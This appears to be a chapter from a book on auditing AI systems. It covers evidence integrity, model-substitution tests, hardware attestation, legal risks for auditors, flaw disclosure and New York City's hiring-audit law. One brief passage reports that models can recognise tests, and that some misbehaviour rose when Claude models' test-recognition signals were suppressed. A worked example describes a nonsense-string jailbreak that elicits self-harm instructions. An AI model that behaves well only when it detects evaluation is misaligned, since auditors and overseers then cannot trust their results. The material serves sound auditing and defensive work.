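An auditor with plenty of access and thousands of answers can still reach the wrong conclusion if the answers came from a different system than the one people use. Evidence integrity is the degree to which her evidence is complete, unaltered and drawn from the system people use. A company can damage it deliberately or by accident, and outsiders often find it hard to tell which.

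### How evidence can mislead

In April 2025 Meta released a language model called Llama 4 Maverick. A different version of it had just taken second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), Meta acknowledged that it had submitted an "experimental chat version", which gave longer answers with more formatting and many emoji. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd.

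In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Meta had at least put "Experimental" in the model's name. The fall of 30 places also exaggerates the difference in quality, because many models on the leaderboard have nearly the same score. But anyone who chose Maverick because it ranked second was relying on evidence about a different model.

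The leaderboard's rules made this easy. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the site before the release, and that nothing guaranteed that a ranked version matched the public one. A company that can test many versions and publish only the best score can rank higher through luck as well as quality. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the test with identical copies is fair regardless of who ran it.

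Data can also be incomplete by accident. Facebook used a research consortium, Social Science One, to give academics a huge dataset on how its users interacted with links. Researchers had been using the data for two years when, in September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that it covered only about half of Facebook's US users. Facebook had left out everyone whose political leanings it could not detect. Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Researchers Probing Site Incomplete Data* (2021) credits the discovery to Fabio Giglietto of Urbino University, who noticed that the data did not match a report Facebook had published about its most widely viewed content.

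A company can give an auditor an explanation of its model that makes the model look fairer than it is. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues define this practice as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical value. Their program searches for simple lists of rules that closely imitate an unfair model but are much less unfair.

Suppose a lender's model approves 300 of 500 men and 250 of 500 women, a gap of 10 percentage points. The lender tells the auditor that the model essentially follows a few rules about income and missed payments. These rules would approve 280 of the men and 270 of the women, a gap of 2 points. They could still match 96% of the model's decisions, differing only by rejecting 20 men it approved and approving 20 women it rejected. An auditor who relied on the rules would therefore miss most of the discrimination.

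Trying such an explanation on new applicants may not expose it. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations selected on one group of people could also rationalise later unfair decisions about others. It is much safer to measure the gap in the model's actual decisions and use explanations only to look for its causes. The auditor should also check whether the cases where the explanation and the model disagree mostly hurt one group.

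**Known questions.** The same problem arises when an auditor announces her test questions. If the company behind the tenants' chatbot knows her 200 questions in advance, it can pass with a chatbot that is fair only on those 200. The chatbot could then get a perfect score and still treat everyone else unfairly. Announcing more questions doesn't fix this, because an auditor can generalise from a sample only if the company could not treat the sample differently from the rest.

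A model may also recognise a test without any help from the company. Apollo Research reports that some forms of misbehaviour increased when Anthropic suppressed the internal signals of this recognition in its models Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

Finally, the product can change after an honest audit. Kirgis and colleagues found that in mid-August 2025 a version of ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as protective behaviour, such as pushing back. By early October the ratio had roughly reversed. An auditor who published the August result in October would have described a model that no longer existed under that name.

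### Comparing the programming interface with the product

The simplest check for an auditor who uses a programming interface (API) is to send some of the same questions through the consumer product. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* describes a careful version of this check, run on seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems between March and May 2026.

The researchers matched each product to the closest model name in the company's API. They switched off memory and, where possible, tools such as web search, and opened a new chat for every question. A program prepared the same question in the product and the API, then submitted both copies within seconds of each other, so an update was unlikely to fall between them. The researchers repeated everything five times, removed the formatting from the answers, and scored both sets in the same way.

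Across nine standard tests, the systems scored an average of 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than in the product. The gap for each system was between 1.9 and 4.6 points, but it was much larger on some individual tests. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points better through the API on a test of whether a model sides with whoever is telling the story. Sometimes the model that ranked higher through the API ranked lower in the product. On a test of social bias, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower in the product (90.8% to 93.9%).

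An auditor can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed number of points from her API results, because the size and direction of the gap vary between models. Kirgis and colleagues found that ChatGPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT-5 behaved somewhat better. The sources behind the answers can also change. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, found that ChatGPT's consumer product relied mostly on editorial and review sites, while the API relied more on manufacturers' and brands' own sites.

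The check mostly takes time. To avoid overloading the sites, the researchers sent at most 150 questions every three hours. At that rate, the tenant audit's 2,000 queries would take 40 hours. The researchers released their software, so other auditors don't have to paste questions in by hand, though a site's terms may forbid automated use.

The comparison does not show why the results differ. When the researchers added publicly circulated versions of the products' hidden instructions, the average size of the accuracy gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. This average counts gaps in either direction, so it is larger than the 3.4-point figure. The researchers also could not confirm that the API and the product ran the same model. An auditor who finds a gap should either test the product itself or limit her conclusions to the API.

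### Testing whether two sets of answers come from the same model

Many companies sell access to models that someone else developed. Running a large model is expensive, so a seller can save money by substituting a smaller model or a compressed copy, in which each weight is stored with fewer digits. The substitution is hard for customers to detect because they see only the text, and even the original model can give different answers to the same question.

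Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a statistical question. The auditor collects answers from a trusted copy of the model and from the seller, using the same prompts and settings. She then calculates

D = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are two answers from the trusted copy to the same prompt, y and y′ are two answers from the seller, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions at which they have the same token.

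Suppose two answers from the trusted copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the seller at 14, and one from each at only 10. D is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. If both sets came from the same model, all three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

To test whether a D of 6 is larger than chance would produce, the auditor pools the answers to each prompt, splits them at random into two new sets, and recalculates D. She does this 1,000 times. If only five of the random splits give a D of 6 or more, a difference this large would be rare between two sets from the same model.

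Gao and colleagues used 250 answers from each side, an average of ten for each of 25 prompts. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for compressed copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies AI text. It detected the mildest compression much less often.

The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. They flagged 11 as different from the weights Meta had published. Some were as far from the published weights as a different model would be. One of the researchers had co-founded Together AI, whose services passed every test, but the team released its code and data, so others can check the method.

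A service may be flagged because its operator added a watermark or made a programming mistake, so a flag doesn't prove that the operator is dishonest or that the service is worse. The test also requires a trusted copy of the model, which outsiders don't have for closed models such as those behind ChatGPT. But they can still detect changes in a closed model. An auditor can save several hundred answers to fixed prompts on the day of her audit, repeat the prompts later, and use the test to check whether the two sets of answers match.

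### What substitution tests miss

A seller can make detection much harder by using the cheaper model for only some of its customers' questions. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from its compressed copy. When 20% came from the copy, the test of Gao and colleagues flagged the mixture no more often than it wrongly flags the original model. For smaller models, the test usually missed even complete replacement by a compressed copy.

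Other ways to identify the model were no better. Asking a model who made it reveals at most its family, and a hidden instruction can change the answer. Programs trained to recognise a model's style were right only about half the time when distinguishing an original from its compressed copy. Checking for identical answers also fails. When Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness and sent 100 questions to several services, the answers never exactly matched those from their own copies of the models, probably because of differences in hardware and software.

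Reported results are much better for newer tests. *KBF* (2026) compares a reseller with the developer's official API by asking questions near the edge of what the model knows. It caught all 155 substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but with so few comparisons, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of running the same model. It detected substitution even when it affected only 10% of answers, using a few hundred requests, a few cents in API charges and a few minutes of computing. All 26 honest services tested met its false-alarm criterion.

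Other researchers have adapted such tests to different questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates what share of requests a service sends to another model, and *AgentProv* (2026) identifies the model behind an AI agent from the tools it chooses.

A test may find no difference between two systems only because it used too few answers. An auditor who wants to claim that the systems are practically the same should use an equivalence test, such as those in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026). She first decides how large a difference would matter, then assumes the difference is at least that large and needs enough data to reject that assumption. A small sample therefore leaves the question open instead of counting in the company's favour.

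### Unannounced queries

All of these tests fail if the company can recognise the auditor's questions. Cai and colleagues warn that a seller could send known test questions to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Auditors therefore need to use questions that the company hasn't seen and send them in a way that looks like ordinary use.

An auditor can also measure whether advance notice affects the results. She collects 400 questions from real tenants and splits them randomly in half. A month before the test, she gives the company one half and keeps the other secret. During the test, she sends all 400 questions in random order from ordinary accounts, spread over the day.

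Because she divided the questions at random, the two halves should be about equally hard. If the chatbot gives wrong answers to 2% of the announced questions and 8% of the secret ones, the company has probably tuned it to the announced ones. About 200 questions in each half are enough to detect a difference of that size reliably, according to the sample-size formula for comparing two error rates. Secret questions cost no more to send than announced ones, but each stays secret for only one test, because it is then in the company's logs.

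A company may notice an audit that is meant to be secret. Humantic AI realised within a week that its new customers were auditing it, and 400 questions about evictions from a handful of new accounts could look just as suspicious. If the secret and announced halves of the audit get equally good answers, the company may not have tuned its system for the audit, or it may have recognised both halves. A model may also recognise artificial questions by their content, even if the audit is secret, which is a good reason to use questions that real people have asked.

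### Checking company data against users' data

An auditor can compare the data a company hands over with records from users. She first has to make the two sources cover the same dates, people and content, or she will mistake a difference in coverage for an error.

For example, Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022), in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, compared the Facebook dataset with browsing data from Nielsen, an audience-measurement company. The table gives the share of clicks on Facebook that went to fake news in December 2018.

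| Data | Share of clicks |
|---|---|
| Nielsen, all links | 2.5% |
| Nielsen, only links that were in Facebook's dataset | 7% |
| Facebook's dataset as first supplied | 10% |
| Facebook's dataset after correction | 7% |

Facebook's figure initially appeared to be four times too high. Most of that gap came from a known rule that limited the dataset to links shared publicly at least 100 times, a threshold that fake news was more likely to pass. When the researchers applied the same restriction to the Nielsen data, the gap shrank to three percentage points, which the missing users accounted for.

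The researchers had published the first three figures in July 2021, about six weeks before Facebook announced the error. But differences between phone and desktop users could also have caused the remaining gap, so the researchers couldn't infer from it that half the users were missing. An auditor can use a cross-check to detect that something is wrong, but she usually needs the company's help to find out what. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which makes it more plausible that it was an accident.

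If the company's dataset contains individual records, the auditor can test it more directly by looking for each data donor in it, with the donors' permission. If half of all users were missing at random, the chance of finding all ten of ten donors would be about one in a thousand. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 1% of users were missing, the auditor would need about 300 donors. METR used a similar idea at OpenAI when it tried to trace messages to the transcripts it had received.

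The calculation assumes that donors are as likely to be missing as anyone else. In the Facebook case, they would probably have been less likely to be missing, because people who volunteer for research on political news tend to have political leanings that Facebook could detect. The auditor should therefore recruit some donors who differ from her usual volunteers. The test also can't detect anything that both sources leave out.

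### Hardware attestation

An auditor can get much stronger evidence than statistics provide if the company cooperates. The protected chips that keep an auditor's questions secret can also show which model answered a customer, if the company runs its service on them and the chip's signed statement covers the weights as well as the software. The auditor records the hash in the statement for the version she audited. If a customer later receives a different hash, the company has changed the weights or the software.

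Cai and colleagues measured what this costs by running a small Llama model on one high-end Nvidia processor, with and without the protection.

| Measure | Requests at once | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms |
| Delay before the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 |

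A busy service would lose only about 3% of its output, so the loss is a weak excuse for refusing, at least for a model this small. The largest models run on many processors, and the loss there could be different.

Attestation works only if companies choose to offer it and auditors can link each hash to a particular model and to software they can inspect. A matching hash proves that the model is the same but doesn't show whether it is fair. It also covers only what runs inside the protected memory, so a company that keeps its content filter or hidden instructions elsewhere can change them without changing the hash. A signed answer to the auditor doesn't prove that customers who receive unsigned answers are using the same system, so ordinary users' software would have to check the signatures too.

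### Zero-knowledge proofs

Attestation requires trust in the chip's manufacturer, which a zero-knowledge proof replaces with a mathematical check. The company first publishes a commitment to its model, a short string that ties the company to specific weights without revealing them. When the model answers a question, the company also produces a proof that the committed model gave this answer to this input. Anyone can check the proof without learning the weights.

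The proof ties an answer to its input, so it would rule out the swapped answers that Goyal and colleagues tried to detect statistically. For a chatbot, the company and the auditor must also fix the source of randomness in advance. Otherwise the company could generate 20 genuine answers, pick the best one and prove that it is genuine.

The main obstacle is the computing needed to produce the proofs. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image-recognition model. At that speed, producing 2,000 proofs in sequence would take 57 days, and a chatbot makes a separate prediction for every token of its reply. Cryptographers have since designed proofs for language models, but Cai and colleagues still described the extra computing as substantial in 2025. An auditor could reduce the computing by demanding proofs for a small random sample of answers,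 provided the company commits to all its answers before it learns which ones she will check.

A valid proof does not show that the committed model treats people fairly, that the company gives the same model to customers who receive no proof, or that the input was what the user typed. If Humantic AI had proved that its scoring model was genuine, the proof would not have shown that the product had added information from the wrong person's LinkedIn page before the model ran.

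## The legal risks of collecting and publishing

An auditor may have to break the company's terms of service to send secret test questions from ordinary accounts. Those terms often forbid false names, scraping, automated queries and attempts to get past safety filters. The company can close her accounts, sue her for breach of contract, or accuse her of breaking laws against hacking or bypassing copy protection. If she collects other people's data, she also takes on legal duties to them.

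### Closed accounts and broken contracts

A company can easily close a researcher's account. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers, so outsiders can't judge the companies' reasons. The case they do describe involves a co-author, the artist Reid Southen, whom Midjourney repeatedly suspended without warning after he found that its image generator had a "visual plagiarism problem". Lost subscription fees quickly add up to hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open new accounts.

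Lawsuits are rarer but much more frightening. Midjourney warned in its terms that if a user's copyright infringement cost it money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". A company suing for breach of contract normally has to show that the breach caused it a loss, and an auditor who pays for 2,000 chatbot answers has cost it very little, even if she gave a false name. But many researchers don't want to test this in court. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X for fear that Elon Musk might sue them.

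### When breaking the terms counts as hacking

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, bans accessing a computer "without authorization" or exceeding authorized access. It allows both prosecutions and private lawsuits. For years it was unclear whether auditors broke this law by violating a website's terms.

In 2016 a group of researchers and a media organisation challenged the law in court. One of the researchers, Christian Sandvig, had proposed using discrimination tests on internet platforms two years earlier. The surviving part of the case concerned two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove. According to *Sandvig v. Barr*, decided by the US District Court for the District of Columbia, they planned to invent job seekers, advertise invented jobs, and check whether hiring sites ranked the candidates differently by race or gender. They would label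 every profile and advert as fake and pay any fees, but the sites' terms still forbade the plan.

The court at first read the law as prohibiting the fake accounts. In March 2020 it ruled instead that breaking a consumer website's terms is not, by itself, a crime under the Act. Researchers could still face private lawsuits. Engadget's *Court finds algorithm bias studies don't violate US anti-hacking law* (2020) noted that the judge thought breaking the terms could lead to civil liability.

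The Supreme Court took up a similar question in *Van Buren v. United States*, about a police officer who had taken money to search a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. In June 2021 the Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they obtain information from parts of a computer that are off-limits to them, not when they misuse parts they are allowed to enter. The researchers' lawyers considered their victory confirmed and dropped their own appeal, according to ACLU of DC's *Sandvig v. Barr*. They had good reason to, but the Court left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off-limits or only a technical barrier, such as a password, can.

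An auditor who signs up and pays like any other customer is fairly safe from federal prosecution, but one who borrows an employee's password is not. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This policy is weaker protection than a law because a later administration can withdraw it. A study of whether a chatbot favours some job applicants also may not count as security research.

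Companies can still bring hacking claims themselves. In 2024 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss part of The New York Times's copyright lawsuit, arguing that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to gather its evidence. A more recent ruling may help auditors. Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot* reports that a federal appeals court lifted an order that stopped Perplexity's AI agent from shopping on Amazon for its users. The court thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had illegally "accessed" its servers. An auditor whose software works through volunteers' accounts could make a similar argument, though the case was about shopping and the decision was only preliminary.

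### X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate

In 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later counted Grok's sexualised images. CCDH had scraped posts to study hate speech on X. According to the Knight Institute's *X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate*, X said that the scraping broke its terms of service and that the research cost it millions of dollars by driving advertisers away.

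A judge dismissed the case on 25 March 2024 under a California law that lets defendants quickly end lawsuits brought to punish them for speaking on public matters. X appealed, arguing that its complaint is about unlawful access and scraping, not about the report (MediaPost, *X Petitions To Revive Claims Against Hate Speech Researchers*). The appeals court heard the case on 30 September 2026 and has yet to rule. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed sceptical. One questioned X's claim for damages, and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information.

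For other auditors, the important issue is which damages X could claim. Scraping some posts adds little to a site's running costs, so those costs alone would hardly justify a lawsuit. If X could also claim the advertising revenue it lost because of what CCDH published, a small non-profit could owe millions for an accurate report.

In May 2024 a judge dismissed another X lawsuit, this one against a company that sells scraped data, partly on copyright grounds, as Techdirt's *Musk’s ExTwitter Fumbles Copyright Law, Loses Data Scraping Lawsuit* (2024) reported. Users, not X, own the copyright in their posts, so X could not use its terms to give itself similar control over copying.

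But an auditor who wins in California may still have to defend herself elsewhere. X is suing the watchdog Media Matters for defamation in Ireland over an article about the platform. A US judge had ordered X to stop, but an appeals court cancelled that order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). Even a weak claim can be expensive to defend against, and CCDH's case has already lasted more than three years.

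### The copyright exemption that researchers did not get

Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It was written for copy protection, but a company could argue that its account bans or safety filters are such measures. The government can grant exemptions every three years and has already granted one for security research. Researchers petitioned for another to cover research on bias and other harmful behaviour in generative AI.

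In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the US Copyright Office, refused to grant the researchers an exemption from Section 1201. The Office found that their difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms, not from Section 1201. On that reasoning, many tests may never have needed an exemption, since typing an unusual question into a chatbot bears little resemblance to bypassing a technical lock. But the refusal left the researchers without a guarantee that Section 1201 did not apply to their work, and even an exemption would not have stopped companies from suspending their accounts.

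### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to criminalise access that bypasses a security measure. According to its preamble, breaking terms of service should not be enough for a prosecution. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, however, it is an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, even if the person bypasses no security measure and does no harm. The Act as passed had no defence for research in the public interest, so an auditor who ignores an explicit ban faces more legal uncertainty in the UK than in the US.

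Copyright law is more permissive. In both the EU and the UK, researchers can copy material for computer analysis if they have lawful access to it, and a contract can't take this right away. The EU exception covers research organisations and cultural institutions, and the UK exception covers non-commercial research. Neither gives an auditor the right to open fake accounts. For very large platforms, eligible researchers can also rely on the EU's Digital Services Act, which overrides terms that forbid scraping public data.

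Data protection law applies even when the information is public. An auditor who scrapes posts by named people, or stores donated chats that mention a donor's sister, must have a legal basis, keep the data secure and collect no more than she needs. Both jurisdictions relax some of these duties for research and journalism. If she loses the data, a regulator can fine her and the people affected can claim compensation. Companies can also cite privacy to justify shutting out an auditor, as Facebook did with the Ad Observatory.

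### What AI companies' terms forbid

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat et al., 2026) compares the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. All five banned some form of "platform abuse", which often included getting around the model's safety measures. Davidson and colleagues conclude that the terms would prohibit independent tests of how easily users can get past those measures. They did not interview researchers, so the comparison doesn't show how often the companies enforce these bans.

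The terms also affect auditors who use a model as a tool. Anthropic forbade systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and OpenAI forbade classifying individuals by their social behaviour or personal traits. An auditor who asks one of these models to sort donated conversations by the users' mood or personality could break the terms without testing the model. OpenAI also required its approval for national security uses, but the terms didn't link to a way to request it.

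### The safe-harbour proposal

Longpre and colleagues want AI companies to make two public promises, a legal and a technical safe harbour. Both would cover tests for traditional security flaws and for any behaviour that a company's rules prohibit, including hate speech and misinformation.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow its published rules. It would treat their testing as authorised under the anti-hacking law, make no claim under Section 1201, and waive any terms that forbid the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would say publicly that she had acted in good faith.

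Under the technical safe harbour, an AI company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would explain suspensions, offer an appeal and restore accounts it had closed by mistake. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might hurt the company.

In return, researchers would have to stay within the systems named in the rules, avoid disrupting them, and report flaws promptly. If they came across other people's data, they would have to stop, report it and delete their copies. They would keep the details of a flaw confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

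Anyone who followed these rules would be protected, whether or not they worked at a university. Good faith would be judged afterwards by their conduct, which they might have to justify in court. Longpre and colleagues consider it essential that the company does not have the final say. A promise of protection is worth very little to a critic if the company can withdraw it by declaring that they acted in bad faith.

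A company can promise not to take action itself, but it can't stop a prosecutor or make it legal to generate images of child abuse to test a filter. Longpre and colleagues therefore want governments to add protections. According to Raji and colleagues, audit schemes in other fields can already give auditors legal immunity.

### Would it protect bad actors?

Longpre and colleagues say the protection depends on conduct, so a criminal whose account was closed could not get it just by claiming to be a researcher, as companies might fear. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud, or sold a flaw instead of reporting it, would have broken the rules and could still be sued.

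This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because courts judge conduct after the event. It is less convincing for the technical safe harbour, because a company that sees an account asking how to make a nerve agent has to decide within minutes whether to block it, before it can know what the person will do with the answer.

Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for them. Each body would have its own access key, which would let the company trace misuse but would also identify the auditor, so her test would no longer be secret. They also suggest letting researchers appeal after a suspension. This keeps the test secret for longer, but the suspension may interrupt it. An appeal seems better for audits of ordinary behaviour, such as whether a chatbot gives women worse career advice, while advance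 approval makes more sense for tests that look like an attack.

### Which companies have adopted it

OpenAI was the first company to act on the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its existing protection for security researchers to "academic research related to model safety", though it was unclear exactly what this covered. In March 2024, Anthropic and Meta had safe harbours only for traditional security research, and both reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide who was acting in good faith.

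Full safe harbours for researchers had apparently not become standard practice by 2026. In January, Brundage and colleagues were still urging the leading companies to publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate. The safe harbours they propose would cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits, but would not protect researchers who misuse sensitive information. In November, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) still listed lost access and legal threats among the risks of probing a model.

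Smaller companies often don't even have a way to receive a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' disclosure policies, found no reporting channel for 96 of the vendors, though it may have missed a few. Another seven refused reports about AI. Tripadvisor, for example, ruled attacks on its AI systems "ineligible".

### Contracts that limit publication

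An auditor who works under contract may be safe from hacking claims but unable to publish what she finds. Raji and colleagues warn that when a non-disclosure agreement covers the findings, the company can share the flattering ones and conceal the rest. US trade-secret law protects someone who confidentially reports a suspected crime to the government, but this protection does not extend to disclosing the same secret in a public report.

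Researchers who use a company's data interface usually have to sign an agreement too. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that these agreements are so strict that they leave academics in "persistent legal jeopardy".

A company has fair reasons to read a report before publication, since it may spot a factual error, a customer's name or an unfixed security hole. The contract can give it, say, 14 days to raise these problems without giving it a veto. The contract should define confidential information narrowly, let the auditor mark every deletion, and name someone outside the company to settle disputes. OpenAI's terms with METR were much looser and let OpenAI remove most kinds of non-public information.

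The auditor also needs the right to correct the company in public. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that said it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to the American Civil Liberties Union's method. The claim left out the legal and ethical problems with how Clearview had collected its photographs. An auditor barred from speaking publicly could not point out such an omission.

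Even an unrestricted right to publish may not make an auditor independent if she depends on the company for her next project. Adan and colleagues treat both the freedom to publish and the ability to keep testing as part of independence.

### Reporting a flaw before publishing it

Publishing some findings could help attackers. In software security, researchers usually handle such findings through coordinated disclosure, in which they tell the maker privately, give it time to fix the problem, and then publish. The practice is about 30 years old, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024). US civilian agencies must have disclosure policies, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act places a similar duty on software makers.

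Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, surveyed 12 systems that accept reports of AI flaws and found them inconsistent. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Only three systems let people report anonymously. Many AI researchers didn't know that these reporting systems existed.

Several of the researchers who built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting AI flaws, had already argued for better reporting by outsiders in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). FLARE-AI follows that paper in accepting reports of anything that lets a system violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects, whether or not anyone has yet been harmed.

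Suppose an auditor finds that adding a string of nonsense to a question makes three companies' chatbots give instructions for self-harm in 14 of 200 attempts. In a FLARE-AI report, she first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Her answers determine which questions follow. Six fields are required, and a full report has up to 30. She should give the model, its version and whether she used the website or the programming interface, because developers say they need these details to fix a problem.

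The system then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. She can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to all three companies, a security agency and a public database at once. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes a further step in which coordination centres would distribute reports by subject. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of one of its models.

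| | Software flaw | AI flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that it exists | An attack usually works or it doesn't | The behaviour appears in some share of attempts |
| Identifying the version | Usually a published version number | Often hidden from users, and the company may change it without notice |
| Telling everyone affected | Established centres coordinate between companies | The finder often has to contact each company herself |
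| Keeping a public record | A shared numbering system | Several databases with different categories |

The first row causes the most trouble because a company that tries the nonsense string five times has about a 70% chance of seeing no failure and may close the report. The auditor therefore has to include the number of attempts as well as her best example. At a large public testing event at the DEF CON hacking conference, organisers required statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes.

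FLARE-AI's developers tested early versions with security researchers, who filed reports on real flaws they had found. The developers have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster fixes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped to shape it, which should make them more likely to read the reports it sends, but the system can't force them to act on those reports.

Auditors are usually advised to save every output, but keeping or sending child abuse images may be a crime, so these images need a different procedure. If an auditor indicates that her report involves such images, FLARE-AI stops the normal report and directs her to the right authorities. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

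A 90-day delay makes sense for the nonsense string, since publishing it would let anyone use it before the companies could respond. Such a long delay is much harder to justify for most findings of discrimination. Attackers can't exploit a report that a hiring product ranks women lower, and more women receive unfairly low scores every week the report is withheld. The auditor should still give the company a chance to correct mistakes, but a couple of weeks is probably enough.

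## Laws and pledges that require an outside audit

A safe harbour protects an auditor who investigates a company, but it doesn't oblige the company to give her access. Some laws now require companies to commission outside audits, and six large AI companies have pledged to do so. How much the public gains depends on which companies need an audit, what standard applies, what the auditor may see, who chooses her, what the company must publish, and what happens after a bad result.

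### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record. Since July 2023, it has required employers to get a yearly bias audit of certain automated tools they use to hire or promote people. The employer picks the auditor, posts a summary of the results on its website and tells candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor can't be anyone who helped use, develop or distribute the tool or who works for the employer, as Mufson, Moss and Lamm explained in *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (2023).

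The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Under the city's rules, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. (DCWP is the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law.) She then works out an impact ratio:

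impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

If a tool selects 30% of women and 50% of men, the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 50 = 0.6. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.6 has complied and can keep using the tool.

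Many tools score candidates instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 500 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1, which suggests the tool is fair. But suppose the employer interviews only people who score above 90, and 120 men and 60 women do. Women are then half as likely as men to get an interview, and the audit would not detect the difference.

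### What the posted audits contain

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked for audit reports and notices from 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The employer decides whether its tool fits that description, so two employers could use the same product and only one would need an audit. An employer with no posted audit may have no such tool, may consider its tool exempt, or may have chosen not to publish its audit. The researchers call this uncertainty "null compliance".

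Employers have a good reason not to publish a bad result. The published ratios could help someone bring a discrimination case, which can cost far more than the maximum fine of $1,500 a day for a violation, or $547,500 a year. The posted audits therefore probably show better results than the unpublished ones.

The city keeps no central collection of audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits in 44 reports up to early November 2024. Some employers had replaced an old report with a new one at the same web address. The law requires a new audit every year, but the researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

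In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, *Null Compliance*, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because each report contains many ratios. Its 13 distinct reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If 4% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about 70% of reports that size would contain at least one low ratio.

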